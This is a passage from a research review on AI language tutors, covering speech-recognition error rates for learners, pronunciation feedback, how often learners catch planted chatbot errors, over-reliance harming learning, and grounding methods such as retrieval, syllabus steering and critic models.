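A speech recogniser's word error rate is the number of words it replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person actually said. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who says "please open the windows" and is transcribed as "open a window". The recogniser has left out one word and replaced two, so the word error rate is 3/4, or 75%.

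The most relevant recent figures come from October 2026. Kellert, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate WER*, tested six systems on seven online Spanish sessions, about three and a half hours in all, with English-speaking learners and their instructors. People transcribed the sessions and kept the learners' mistakes in the text. Four of the systems were ready-made:

| Recogniser | Instructors | Learners |
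|---|---|---|
| Muse Voice Transcribe (Meta) | 12.8% | 22.9% |
| MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 28.2% | 50.9% |
| Zoom captions | 29.0% | 54.3% |

Even the best system made more than two errors for every ten words a learner said. Zoom's captions, which required no extra effort from a teacher, had more than five. The human transcripts preserved the learners' mistakes, so the error rates include cases where a recogniser replaced a wrong form with the right one, but they don't show how common those cases were. Kellert and colleagues warn that a lower error rate doesn't guarantee a more useful transcript for feedback.

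Beginners also mix languages, for example by asking *¿Cómo se dice* "tired"? and then carrying on in Spanish. Muse's error rate was 14.1% in turns that were entirely Spanish, 20.4% in mixed turns and 22.9% in turns that were entirely English. A recogniser that handles fluent Spanish well may therefore make more errors when a beginner runs out of words and asks for help.

Recognisers do far better with clear recordings in English. McGuire tested five of them on recordings of 24 people with six different first languages. The best error rates were 5.4% for sentences read aloud and 6.3% for stories that speakers told in their own words from pictures or a similar prompt. McGuire's measure is slightly different because it also counts added words in the total, but that explains little of the gap. His benchmark error rate for human transcribers was about 5.8%.

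The comparison with the Spanish lessons isn't a fair test of the two languages, because McGuire's speakers recorded themselves in a laboratory, while many of Kellert's learners were beginners talking over the internet with other people. Reading aloud also hides silent repair. The sentences came from old books and were already grammatical, so a recogniser had few grammar mistakes to remove. A company could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy on a test like that without knowing whether its recogniser preserves learners' mistakes, such as *soy cansado*.

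*Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (2025) found that recognition errors also vary with the learner's CEFR level, and that uneven training data can't fully explain the pattern. General recognisers are trained mostly on native speech, which lacks learners' mistakes and long pauses.

Kellert and colleagues trained MOSS further on 15.6 hours of similar Spanish lessons, and its error rate for learners fell from 38.8% to 24.0%, close to Muse's. Adding larger collections of bilingual conversation and learner speech from elsewhere did not lower it further. Training Whisper on the same lessons reduced its error rate for learners only from 50.9% to 47.4%.

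When software transcribes a recording of a class, it also has to identify who is speaking, or a teacher may see one student's mistakes under another's name. Muse produced the best transcripts but was worse than MOSS at identifying speakers, though Kellert and colleagues could not compare the systems on exactly the same recordings.

### Pronunciation feedback

A transcript is especially unsuited to judging pronunciation, because spelling leaves out most of how the learner spoke. If someone says "sheep" with the vowel of "ship" and the speech recogniser writes "sheep", the transcript contains no error for the tutor to correct.

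*Unlocking Large Audio-Language Models for Interactive Language Learning* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 900 recordings of people reading English sentences aloud. Experts had marked the mispronounced words. In one set-up, a speech recogniser transcribed each recording, and an LLM pointed out the differences between the transcript and the original sentence.

These chains found only 3% to 18% of the mispronounced words, and better recognisers made the results worse. With Llama 3.1 as the LLM, the chain found 12.1% of the mispronounced words using the small version of Whisper, 10.2% using the medium version and 8.4% using the large one. Liu and colleagues think the stronger recognisers handle accents so well that they transcribe the intended word even when it is mispronounced. A change that improves a tutor's understanding of learners can therefore make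 it miss more of their pronunciation errors.

Some newer models process the recording directly. An audio encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, and another component converts them into a form that the language model can process alongside text. This can give the model details of pronunciation that a transcript would lose. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-Audio and trained their own model on 2,700 examples of pronunciation feedback. The last column below is derived from the other two.

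| System | Mispronounced words found | Flagged words that were mispronounced | False alarms for every 100 mispronounced words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large and Llama 3.1 | 8.4% | 52.8% | 8 |
| Best chain (Wav2vec2 Base and Llama 3.1) | 17.8% | 53.8% | 15 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 41.3% | 52.7% | 37 |
| Model trained for the task | 87.7% | 48.9% | 92 |

Direct audio helped the models find far more errors, but it didn't make their warnings more trustworthy. The experts had accepted about half the words each system flagged. The specially trained model found nearly nine in ten mispronunciations, but it also gave almost as many false alarms as correct warnings. Learners who act on its advice would spend about half their time changing sounds that were already acceptable.

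OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-4o-Audio, so these figures do not measure the best tutors today. But the test was easier than conversation in one respect, because the system was given the sentence the learner was trying to say. In free conversation, a tutor must infer the intended word before it can assess the pronunciation.

A program can also compare the sounds directly. *LLMersion* (2026) describes a tutor that breaks the learner's recording into individual speech sounds, does the same to a synthetic voice reading the same text, and lists the sounds that the learner replaced, left out or added. Because no step involves guessing words, the program is less likely to silently correct the learner's mistakes. Learners see a warning that the tutor checks only whether they produced the sounds, not their rhythm or intonation.

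### A test of ChatGPT's voice modes

A model that can detect spoken mistakes may still not point them out. *Customizing ChatGPT for Second Language Speaking Practice* (Meng, 2026), a small pilot study, compared two of ChatGPT's voice modes. Standard Voice Mode transcribed speech before answering, while Advanced Voice Mode used GPT-4o to process the sound directly. Meng tried each mode with and without instructions to act as a supportive language tutor. All four versions ran a practice interview based on IELTS, an international English exam, and received similar or identical answers.

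Meng sorted the sentences in ChatGPT's replies by purpose. Without the tutor instructions, neither mode gave any corrective feedback. With them, corrections made up 22% of the sentences in Standard mode and 7.7% in Advanced mode. Encouragement and other emotional support made up about 42% in both modes, so Advanced mode gave more than five times as much support as correction.

The study covers a single case, and Meng did the sorting alone. The percentages measure how much of the talk was correction, so they don't show which mode caught more errors or whether the corrections were right. Avouris also found with Gemini that asking a voice tutor for corrections doesn't guarantee that it will give any.

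### Languages with less training text

A learner of Icelandic can face all these problems with a model that is also weaker in Icelandic. In Burkert and colleagues' translation test, models generally preserved less meaning in languages with little text online.

Translation scores don't give an error rate for tutoring, however. The grammar sentences in the same study are closer to a tutor's work, but the linguists had kept only those that models got wrong. The difference between those results and the 97% to 100% that recent models scored on ordinary English errors therefore can't fairly be attributed to the language alone.

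There is stronger reason to expect the remedies to work less well in small languages. Jin and colleagues needed Japanese vocabulary lists graded by difficulty and a large collection of web text sorted by level, and Kogan and colleagues needed a program that could judge the CEFR level of English messages. Anyone who wants to stop a tutor from drifting in Icelandic or Basque must first find or build equivalents.

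An LLM can't necessarily fill the gap. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan cited an attempt to have models write vocabulary lists for each CEFR level in five languages, but it had problems outside English. They also noted that most research on controlling the difficulty of models' language had used English.

Speech recognition raises the same difficulty, because developers need recordings of learners as well as native speakers. The Spanish result is encouraging because training on just 15.6 hours of lessons made a large difference. But MOSS could already transcribe Spanish fairly well before that training, and people had to correct every transcript by hand. The same number of hours may achieve less in a language that the recogniser transcribes much less accurately to begin with.

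Translated EU documents probably help models with Maltese, but they contain little casual conversation. A model that learned Maltese mainly from them might be better at formal writing than at small talk with a beginner.

Languages with few speakers often lack both text for training AI tutors and human teachers. Iceland, for example, has only about 400,000 people to write web pages and become language teachers. Few people abroad study Icelandic, so a company earns little by improving its Icelandic tutor, and a learner in another country may have no teacher nearby. The learners who find an AI tutor most attractive are therefore the least likely to have someone who can check its answers.

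The same few experts would also have to test the tutors. A company can hire several English teachers to mark the same explanations and see how often they disagree. For a small language, it may struggle to find even two people who know the grammar, have taught beginners and have time to do the marking. Errors can then remain in a tutor longer because fewer users know the language well enough to report them.

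## Do learners notice wrong answers, and do the errors harm learning?

Learners miss most of the mistakes that researchers plant in a chatbot's answers, even when paid to look for them. A learner who asks a tutor to explain the difference between *ser* and *estar* would already need to know that difference to judge the explanation. Fluent wording makes mistakes harder to notice, because people tend to take it as a sign of competence.

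An unnoticed mistake can teach a learner something false. Correct answers can also hold back learning when the tutor does work that the learner needed to do. Researchers have studied both harms, but mostly in mathematics and related subjects.

### Mistakes that nobody reports

Learners don't always point out an AI tutor's wrong answers. *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024) describes SAM, an AI assistant that answered questions about a lecture. Most users said they had noticed no incorrect answers. Two machine learning experts then checked SAM's answers and found 97.6% factually correct. No user had pointed out a wrong answer in their messages, probably because the material was new to them.

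SAM made too few mistakes to be a good test of how many mistakes people catch. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* by planting mistakes.

### The Stevens experiment

Tiffany Li of Stevens Institute of Technology and her colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics. They recruited 177 college students and adult learners to work through practice problems on a site resembling the online course platform Coursera. Participants could ask the chatbot for help at any time, and they also had an online textbook and access to search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small cash bonus for using it.

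*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025) reports that learners had, on average, about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot made none got 60% to 66% on the same problems. The errors also harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy, or people's belief in their own ability to do a task. A learner who follows a false rule and then fails the problems may blame themselves rather than the chatbot.

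The drop in practice scores doesn't measure what people remembered later, because someone who copied a false answer lost the mark even if they forgot it a minute afterwards. The study was also quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups could explain part of the gap, though the gap is very large. The 15% may miss cases where participants noticed an error but didn't report it. But instructions and a bonus encouraged participants to look for problems, and learners at home have neither.

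Non-native English speakers and people who had used chatbots less were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell most among women and people with little knowledge of statistics.

Many participants checked an answer only if it contradicted something they already knew. This works for an expert, but a beginner knows very little that a false answer could contradict. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less reported more of its errors correctly. Li suggests introducing such chatbots only when students know the basics and are preparing for a test, not when they are first learning a concept.

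### What carries over to languages?

The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the experiment tested how well people spot mistakes, not how good a particular model is. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may not be any easier to notice. If language learners also caught 15% of errors, and 5% of explanations were wrong, as in Preply's test, a learner who read 100 explanations would see about five wrong ones and miss about four.

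Much like a beginner in statistics, a beginner in Spanish doesn't know enough about *estar* to notice that a rule about it is false. The finding about non-native speakers may matter even more for languages, because some tutors explain things in the language being learned. A learner who struggles to follow an explanation is less able to question it, though Li and colleagues' result doesn't show that reading difficulties caused the lower reporting rate.

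The fall in practice scores may not carry over to language learning. A false statistical rule produces a wrong answer, but a language tutor can correct a sentence properly and give a false reason for the correction. The learner's sentence is then correct, so the score doesn't drop and the learner has no reason to suspect the explanation. Learners can check some things easily, such as a noun's gender in a dictionary, but checking a rule about when to use a tense takes longer, and they have to understand the grammar book's explanation.

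### What language learners notice

Some older evidence suggests that language learners don't accept everything a computer tells them. Shen, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *From process to product*, cite a study of Pigai, a Chinese program that scores and corrects English essays. Pigai's comments varied greatly in accuracy, and so did the share that students acted on:

| Type of comment | Comments that were correct | Comments that students acted on |
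|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, such as punctuation | 98% | 74% |
| Grammar | 58% | 51% |
| Which words go together | 22% | 12% |

Students followed the less accurate types of comment less often, but these figures don't show whether they could tell a wrong comment from a right one of the same type. If they chose which grammar comments to follow at random, 42% of those they followed were wrong. The problem is harder with current LLMs. A student can learn to ignore a type of comment that is wrong four times out of five, but that doesn't work when one explanation in twenty is wrong and looks like the other nineteen.

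Shen and colleagues also cite a study of users of two programs that corrected articles and prepositions. In response to suggestions, 22% of the users searched online and 32% put the suggestions into their text.

Stronger learners should catch more mistakes because they have more knowledge to check an explanation against. *When LLMs Hallucinate*, by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, reports a mathematics experiment in which learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising false feedback. Extending this to language tutors is still an inference, and it may not hold for every question, because advanced learners also ask about subtler points.

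Annamalai, Nasor and colleagues (2026), in *Students' experiences of using ChatGPT for English language learning*, interviewed 25 students at a Malaysian public university who had used ChatGPT for English for at least five months. The students had scored in Bands 2 and 3 on a national English test, which are the levels of "basic" and "modest" users. They said ChatGPT helped them with grammar, writing and conversation, and let them work more independently. They also said that it gave wrong or nonsensical answers, and that they had trouble being sure its content was accurate.

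These are students' own reports, so they don't measure how well students notice errors. Students can't report the mistakes they missed, and something they took for a mistake may have been correct. The study also selected people who had kept using ChatGPT, which would leave out anyone who gave up because of bad answers. The participants used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4, both far behind current models.

Even learners who notice a mistake may not become more careful. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) compared computer science students' reactions to tutors they believed were human and tutors they believed were AI. Students noticed five mistakes by each kind of tutor. They rated a tutor lower after a mistake but usually excused the mistake, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it.

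One AI tutor accepted a student's statement that some code removed the "non-string variables" from a list, though it removed the string variables. The student noticed the mistake only after seeing the model answers, and said that AI "doesn't remember a lot, I guess". Learners in free conversation have no model answers to check the tutor's verdict against.

### Do warnings and training help?

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) tested a similar notice on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised solving equations with help from Maddox, a cartoon fox. A randomly chosen minority saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw only a request to read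 his guidance carefully.

Oddly, the warned pupils asked Maddox for more hints than the others did, averaging 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. Both groups made about the same number of errors and took about the same time. The researchers had written all of Maddox's hints in advance and none contained a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning helps learners spot one.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, changed the chatbot's replies instead. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues concluded that the expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners need a way to stay engaged when they stop relying on the chatbot.

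If a tutor hedges every answer, the learner can't tell from the hedges which ones to check. Suppose that 5 explanations in 100 are wrong. If the tutor puts a warning on all 100, each one still has a 95% chance of being right. If it could warn about only ten and include four of the wrong ones, 40% of those ten would be wrong, and they would be worth checking.

Li and colleagues also found that shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but learners didn't consult other sources any more often. Someone setting up a language tutor could easily ask it to keep its explanations short, but would also need to give learners a reason to check a grammar book.

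None of these experiments trained language learners to find false explanations, but there is some reason to think it could work. Nagashima and colleagues cite research in which students who corrected faulty worked examples gained a deeper understanding than those who studied only correct ones. A teacher could do something similar by asking the class which of three explanations of *ser* and *estar* is false.

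### Learning less because the tutor did the work

AI tools can also harm learning when their answers are correct. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* reviews research on students who use general-purpose AI tools. In several studies, these students produced better work than their classmates, but they lost that advantage in exams without the tool and sometimes did worse. The OECD warns of "metacognitive laziness", in which students stop planning and checking their own thinking. Tools with a clear teaching purpose tended to produce more lasting gains.

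*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the strongest experiment behind this warning. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes at a large high school in Türkiye in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students did practice problems and sat a closed-book exam on very similar ones. The practice and the exam both counted towards their grades.

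The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on GPT-4 with an instruction to act as a tutor. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes from teachers, and instructions to give hints and never the full answer. The table adds the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average score of the students without one:

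| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and its students did about as well on the exam as those who had used only books. The GPT Base students didn't think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor students thought they had done better on the exam than they had. So learners can misjudge how much a tutor is helping them, as well as whether its answers are right.

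GPT Base also made many mistakes, so its students could have done badly on the exam because they had learned faulty methods. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tests this explanation. The researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of 57 practice problems ten times. It was right 51% of the time, used a faulty method 42% of the time and made arithmetic errors 8% of the time. Each exam problem had a matching practice problem, so the researchers could check whether students did worse on the exam where GPT Base had been wrong in practice.

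GPT Base's faulty methods lowered students' practice scores but had no clear effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much, although students should find them easier to catch. Most of the students' messages also just asked for the answer. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had mainly used GPT Base as a "crutch", copying its answers without working through the problems.

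That conclusion is well supported, but the trial is weaker evidence that false explanations do no harm. Always seeing a faulty method was estimated to lower exam scores by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a substantial loss is still possible. Students who copy an answer without reading the method also can't learn a false method from it, but someone who asks a language tutor to explain *estar* will probably read the explanation.

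Current models would get far more of these problems right. But if copying was the main cause of the harm, better answers alone wouldn't prevent it and might make copying more tempting. The trial was also limited to one subject in one school over a short period, when chatbots were still a novelty (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). A newer working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (June 2026), also raises concern about students handing over their thinking, though the education think tank FutureEd cautions that no single study settles how much harm AI does.

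Language learners can copy by asking for a sentence. A beginner who types "How do I say I'm tired today?" gets *Hoy estoy cansado* and can send it to a friend without choosing between *ser* and *estar*. Šekrst and Kovačić argue that learners who let an LLM write for them can produce polished text without testing their own ideas about the language, so their underlying ability may not change.

Research on older essay-correction software shows a similar gap, though less consistently. In one study that Shen and colleagues cite, students' revised drafts were more accurate than their first drafts, but the essays they wrote after the course were no more accurate than those they wrote before it. In another study of the same program, however, students made fewer errors in a new essay they wrote without its help.

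### Do rare errors wash out?

Learners also get a lot of correct language from the tutor and other sources, so an occasional false explanation may do little lasting damage. A beginner who believes that *soy cansado* is right will soon come across *estoy cansado* in songs, messages and textbooks. If learners test their guesses about a language, as Corder thought, they should eventually drop the ones that keep failing.

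Some evidence suggests that flawed feedback can be better than none. Steinbach and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to receive correct feedback, half-wrong feedback, entirely wrong feedback or no feedback on twelve mathematics problems. The learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more than those who received none. They were also more confused and spent longer on the problems. Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed that something was wrong and had to work things out for themselves.

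But feedback that is always wrong gives learners many chances to become suspicious. An AI tutor in real use is wrong only occasionally, as in the Stevens experiment, where people missed most of the errors. In Steinbach and colleagues' study, the half-wrong feedback comes closest to this, and it did not produce a significant gain. They measured improvement with the same questions before and after each lesson, so the study doesn't show how well the knowledge lasted.

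Shen and colleagues followed 42 Chinese university students who used Pigai to revise five English essays. The weaker students' accuracy improved most, even though the earlier study had found that barely more than half of Pigai's grammar comments were correct. Shen's study had no comparison group without Pigai, so part of the improvement may have come from the practice of writing five essays.

Correct explanations outweigh wrong ones most easily when the errors are random. If a tutor explained a rule wrongly 5% of the time and each explanation were independent, a learner who asked about it ten times would get at least nine correct explanations in 91% of cases. But a model that is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one will repeat the error. Learners also see few correct examples of isolated exceptions, where models are probably weakest.

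A learner can keep believing a false explanation even after a lot of correct input. If a learner believed GPT-4's claim that German uses the dative for a number of rooms, every advertisement for a flat *mit 2 Zimmern* would seem to confirm it. Only a sentence such as *ich habe 2 Zimmer* would contradict it, and the learner would have to connect that sentence with the tutor's claim.

None of these studies checked whether a language tutor's errors appeared in what learners wrote or said weeks later. Bastani and colleagues came closest to tracing individual errors, but they studied mathematics and gave the exam in the same session. Researchers could study this without deliberately misleading anyone. They could search a tutor's records for false explanations of a rule, then compare how learners who had read them used the rule later with how similar learners used it after reading a correct explanation.

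## Can better grounding do the teacher's checking?

Learners overlook most of a tutor's wrong answers, so something else has to catch them. One option is grounding, which means tying the tutor's answers to checked material or rules. A developer or teacher can do this with detailed instructions, course materials, a syllabus, a grammar checker or a second model. In tests, some of these methods have greatly reduced missed errors and unsuitable vocabulary. There is much less evidence that they prevent false explanations.

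### Detailed instructions

The easiest method is to write a better prompt. When Šekrst and Kovačić gave GPT-4o a general prompt, it found 4 of 18 scientific terms. It found 17 when they used a detailed prompt that named the learner's course and topic and asked the model to flag informal wording. The additional terms included "lipophilic", "carotenoid" and "cardiovascular".

The paper's totals vary. It also gives these results out of 19, and in its comparison of six models, GPT-4o found only two terms with the general prompt. The improvement is large by any of these counts.

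GPT-4o had evidently already learned the vocabulary, and the prompt got the model to use it. Instructions can't supply information that a model lacks. If a model has learned the wrong gender for a rare German noun, telling it to check genders carefully gives it no new information about that noun.

The detailed prompt may also encourage rewriting. GPT-5 found 17 of 18 terms with it but scored only 0.192 on GLEU, the measure of shared wording, compared with 0.494 under the general prompt. Šekrst and Kovačić attribute the low score to extensive rewriting. A student would get the right terms, but in a sentence much less like their own.

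Instructions help less when the tutor misunderstands what the learner is trying to say. *When Scaffolding Breaks* (2025) reports on school pupils in Korea who used an LLM to write English sentences in class. They produced 632 sentences in one autumn term, and 86.2% of those by the weaker pupils were grammatical. Some of the ungrammatical sentences began in Korean word order. In one case the model translated the pupil's words one at a time, and the pupil got unnatural English. A teacher could add a rule that the tutor must first ask what the pupil means, but the teacher would have to notice the problem before adding it.

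### Retrieval from course materials

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds relevant passages from the course materials to the model's input, can give the model information it lacks. To find those passages, software turns each passage and the learner's sentence into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then compares the lists, usually with this formula:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

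Here a and b are the two lists, treated as arrows in space. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Šekrst and Kovačić used textbooks and lecture materials on food science, which they split into 390 overlapping passages of about 800 words. Adding the ten closest passages to the detailed prompt left GPT-4o's score at 17 of 18. GPT-5's rose from 17 to 18, the only perfect score in the study. They then tried shorter and fewer passages with GPT-5:

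| Length of each passage | Passages added | Approximate words added | Terms found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 0 | 17 of 18 |
| 200 words | 5 | 1,000 | 15 of 18 |
| 200 words | 10 | 2,000 | 15 of 18 |
| 800 words | 5 | 4,000 | 15 of 18 |
| 800 words | 10 | 8,000 | 18 of 18 |

Three of the four retrieval set-ups did worse than no retrieval. Šekrst and Kovačić suspect that the short passages lacked enough context. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, because it told the model to flag an everyday term if the reference material showed a scientific equivalent. A model that followed this literally would skip any term missing from the passages.

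The perfect score is also only one term better than the score without retrieval, and the researchers had picked that set-up after preliminary tests of others. A teacher who uploads a textbook to a chatbot usually can't choose the length or number of retrieved passages, so they can't tell which row of the table applies.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists two ways the search itself can fail. It may miss the passage that contains the answer, or return passages only loosely related to the question. Grammar questions seem especially prone to both failures. A search for passages close in meaning to *Hoy soy cansado* might return a dialogue about sleep instead of the page on *ser* and *estar*, because the sentence is about being tired.

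One remedy, described in *Encode Errors* (2026), is to find sentences with similar grammatical errors and give the model their corrections as examples. On standard tests, this method scored 4.36 points higher in English and 4.56 points higher in German than the best earlier method, which searched by written explanations of the errors. The scores measure the quality of corrections, so the gain may not extend to explanations.

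Even with the right page in its input, the model writes the explanation itself and can misapply the rule. Retrieval also doesn't help if a speech recogniser has already changed the learner's *soy* to *estoy*.

### Keeping to a syllabus

A tutor's replies can also be unsuitable because they use words and grammar the class hasn't reached. The teacher can list the permitted material in the prompt, or a developer can steer the model's word choice as it writes. In the test by Jin and colleagues, steering made Japanese replies much easier to understand, but it depends on good data about which words are difficult. Even their automatic measure of difficulty had gaps, because it treated any word missing from its vocabulary lists as one the learner knew.

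Glandorf, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots*, applied steering to grammar. They started from the English Grammar Profile, which lists 1,222 grammar skills and the CEFR level of each. One A2 skill is following a superlative with "in" and a place, as in "the biggest room in the house". A teacher chooses some skills, and the chatbot has to use them in its replies.

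With a prompt alone, GPT-3.5 included 38.6% of the requested forms and a small version of Llama 3 included 43.2%. Steering raised Llama's figure to 59.3%. Adding extra training raised it to 63.7%, but produced the worst replies of all the methods. Results also varied by form. The models included negatives with "can" in up to 92.4% of cases, but reported speech with "would" in fewer than 8%. Current models are much stronger and may follow a prompt better.

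Steering needs a detector for each form, a small program that predicts whether a sentence will contain it. Glandorf and colleagues built detectors for 53 forms and kept the 28 that were right at least 80% of the time. They estimated that covering the whole list would take more than 1,200 hours of human labelling. The programs that steered the model were trained on the same example sentences as the ones that counted its successes, so the 59.3% may be somewhat too high.

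Limiting a tutor's vocabulary and grammar can make it easier to follow, but doesn't ensure that its statements are true. For example, a tutor can state a false rule about *estar* using only beginner's words.

### A Korean tutor built from class material

In *Custom GPT as mediator*, Kim (2026) combined several of these methods in a second-semester Korean course that Kim taught at an American university. Kim built a chatbot on GPT-4o using an OpenAI tool that requires no programming, uploaded lesson files and slides, restricted the chatbot to vocabulary and grammar from the course, and changed the target grammar each week. Ten students typed to it in Korean for about 15 minutes a week over four weeks. The 33 transcripts contained 280 turns.

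The instructions included ten sample dialogues and four steps for responding to a mistake. The chatbot was to first ask the student to say the sentence again, then repeat the wrong form and ask if it was correct. If that failed, it was to offer the wrong and right forms as a choice, and give the answer with a short explanation only as the last step. The early steps withhold the answer, like the teacher prompts that led to the most repair in Lyster and Ranta's French classes.

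Kim found that the chatbot rarely went beyond the class material, but gave no count. The chatbot followed the steps less consistently. It sometimes merged the first two into one message, asking "Is that correct? Can you say that again?" It skipped the second step with a student who had misspelled "I have to do homework" twice.

The chatbot also let students avoid difficult forms. One student misspelled *jinjja* ("really") as *chinja*. When the chatbot asked for another try, the student wrote *aju* ("very") instead. The chatbot praised the new sentence and moved on, so the student never had to spell *jinjja* correctly. Kim warns that too much tolerance of this kind could let errors become permanent.

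Some errors went uncorrected because of the prompt. Under the version Kim published, the chatbot need not correct mistakes outside the week's grammar if the meaning is clear. A count of uncorrected errors would therefore include both errors GPT-4o failed to detect and errors the prompt allowed it to leave alone.

By the last session, students wrote longer sentences with more varied vocabulary. The share of corrections that ended with the right form rose from 93% to 99%, but that change was not statistically significant. The study had no control group, and the students were taking Korean classes throughout, so the chatbot may not have caused the improvement. The study is useful evidence that a teacher can keep a chatbot close to a syllabus, but Kim gives no figure for how often the chatbot's own Korean or its explanations were correct.

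### Lists of changes and grammar rules

Some explanations are wrong because the model misidentifies what the correction changed. In the German test by Song and colleagues, GPT-4 described 120 changes in sentences that contained only 90. It did much better when given a list of the changes.

To make such a list automatically, software first finds the longest runs of words that the learner's sentence and the corrected one share. The remaining differences form a rough set of changes, which a model then divides up and sorts by type. At this step, however, models tended to record a moved word as one deletion and one insertion instead of a single move.

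The list makes it harder for the tutor to skip a change or invent one. But the list is based on the corrected sentence, so the tutor will still explain false corrections and won't explain errors that the correction missed. Newer models may not need this extra step. In the test by Coyne and colleagues, it gave GPT-4o no clear advantage.

A rule-based grammar checker uses patterns that experts wrote instead of an LLM's judgment. It looks up properties of each word, such as gender and case, and if the sentence matches a pattern, it displays a message the experts also wrote. For example, a rule could flag *mit 2 Zimmer* because *mit* requires the dative and the noun lacks the dative ending. The same sentence always gets the same response, and a linguist can approve every message in advance.

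Such rules work badly when the right form depends on what the learner means. *Soy aburrido* ("I'm boring") and *estoy aburrido* ("I'm bored") are both grammatical, so a checker that looks only for faulty patterns will accept either. An LLM can use the rest of the conversation to guess which one the learner meant.

Rules also take a lot of work to write. LISP Tutor, an early programming tutor, needed 475 of them to cover students' common errors, according to *AutoTutor meets Large Language Models* (Pal Chowdhury, Zouhar and Sachan, 2024). Song and colleagues decided against using ERRANT, a rule-based program that lists the changes in corrected English sentences, partly because adapting it to each new language takes great effort.

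Developers can combine rules with an LLM. *Exploiting the English Grammar Profile for L2 grammatical analysis with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that looks for grammar skills in learners' essays and uses them to predict the writer's proficiency. Adding an LLM to the rules substantially improved the predictions. However, correcting a sentence requires judging that particular sentence correctly, while an estimate of someone's level can be useful even if the system misjudges a few sentences.

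### A second model as checker

A company could have a second model review each answer before the learner sees it. The benefit depends on how many of the first model's mistakes the second one catches:

mistakes that reach the learner = e × (1 − c)

In this formula, e is the share of answers that are wrong, and c is the share of those wrong answers that the checker catches and repairs. In Preply's test, about 5% of GPT-5.4's explanations were wrong, and GPT-5.5 caught at most about a fifth of them. Even if it had repaired every one it caught, about 4% of the explanations would still have been wrong.

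Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGEC*, measured the effect of a checker on Chinese corrections. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, corrected each sentence. The checker compared the correction with the original and wrote a criticism, and Qwen then tried again. The table shows the results after one round, including F0.5, the combined score that counts precision more heavily than recall:

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
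|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 11.5% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-8B without special training | 20.4% | 8.4% | 15.9 |
| Trained checker, verdict only | 20.1% | 14.1% | 18.5 |
| Trained checker, full criticism | 47.6% | 42.2% | 46.4 |

Having Qwen check its own work made the corrections worse. Training the checker improved them, as did telling Qwen what was wrong rather than only that something was wrong. The training examples came from another model, which had access to the right answers and wrote criticisms of faulty corrections. The researchers kept a criticism only if it led Qwen to the exact reference answer, which left 253,223 examples. Two graduate students reviewed 200 of these and judged the advice sound in 95% of cases, so some bad advice remained after filtering.

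The best system started with a version of Qwen trained on corrections, then used several rounds of criticism and a vote. It reached 67% precision and 46% recall on one test set, so it missed more than half of the experts' corrections. It also produced about four times as much text as the trained Qwen alone, which adds cost and would probably slow down a live tutor.

For one sentence, the checker kept switching its recommendation between two acceptable phrases, equivalent to "a foundation for" and "a safeguard for". A learner who followed this advice would change a correct phrase and then change it back. Chang and colleagues want the system to criticise learners' own attempts at correction, but these tests used a model in place of a learner.

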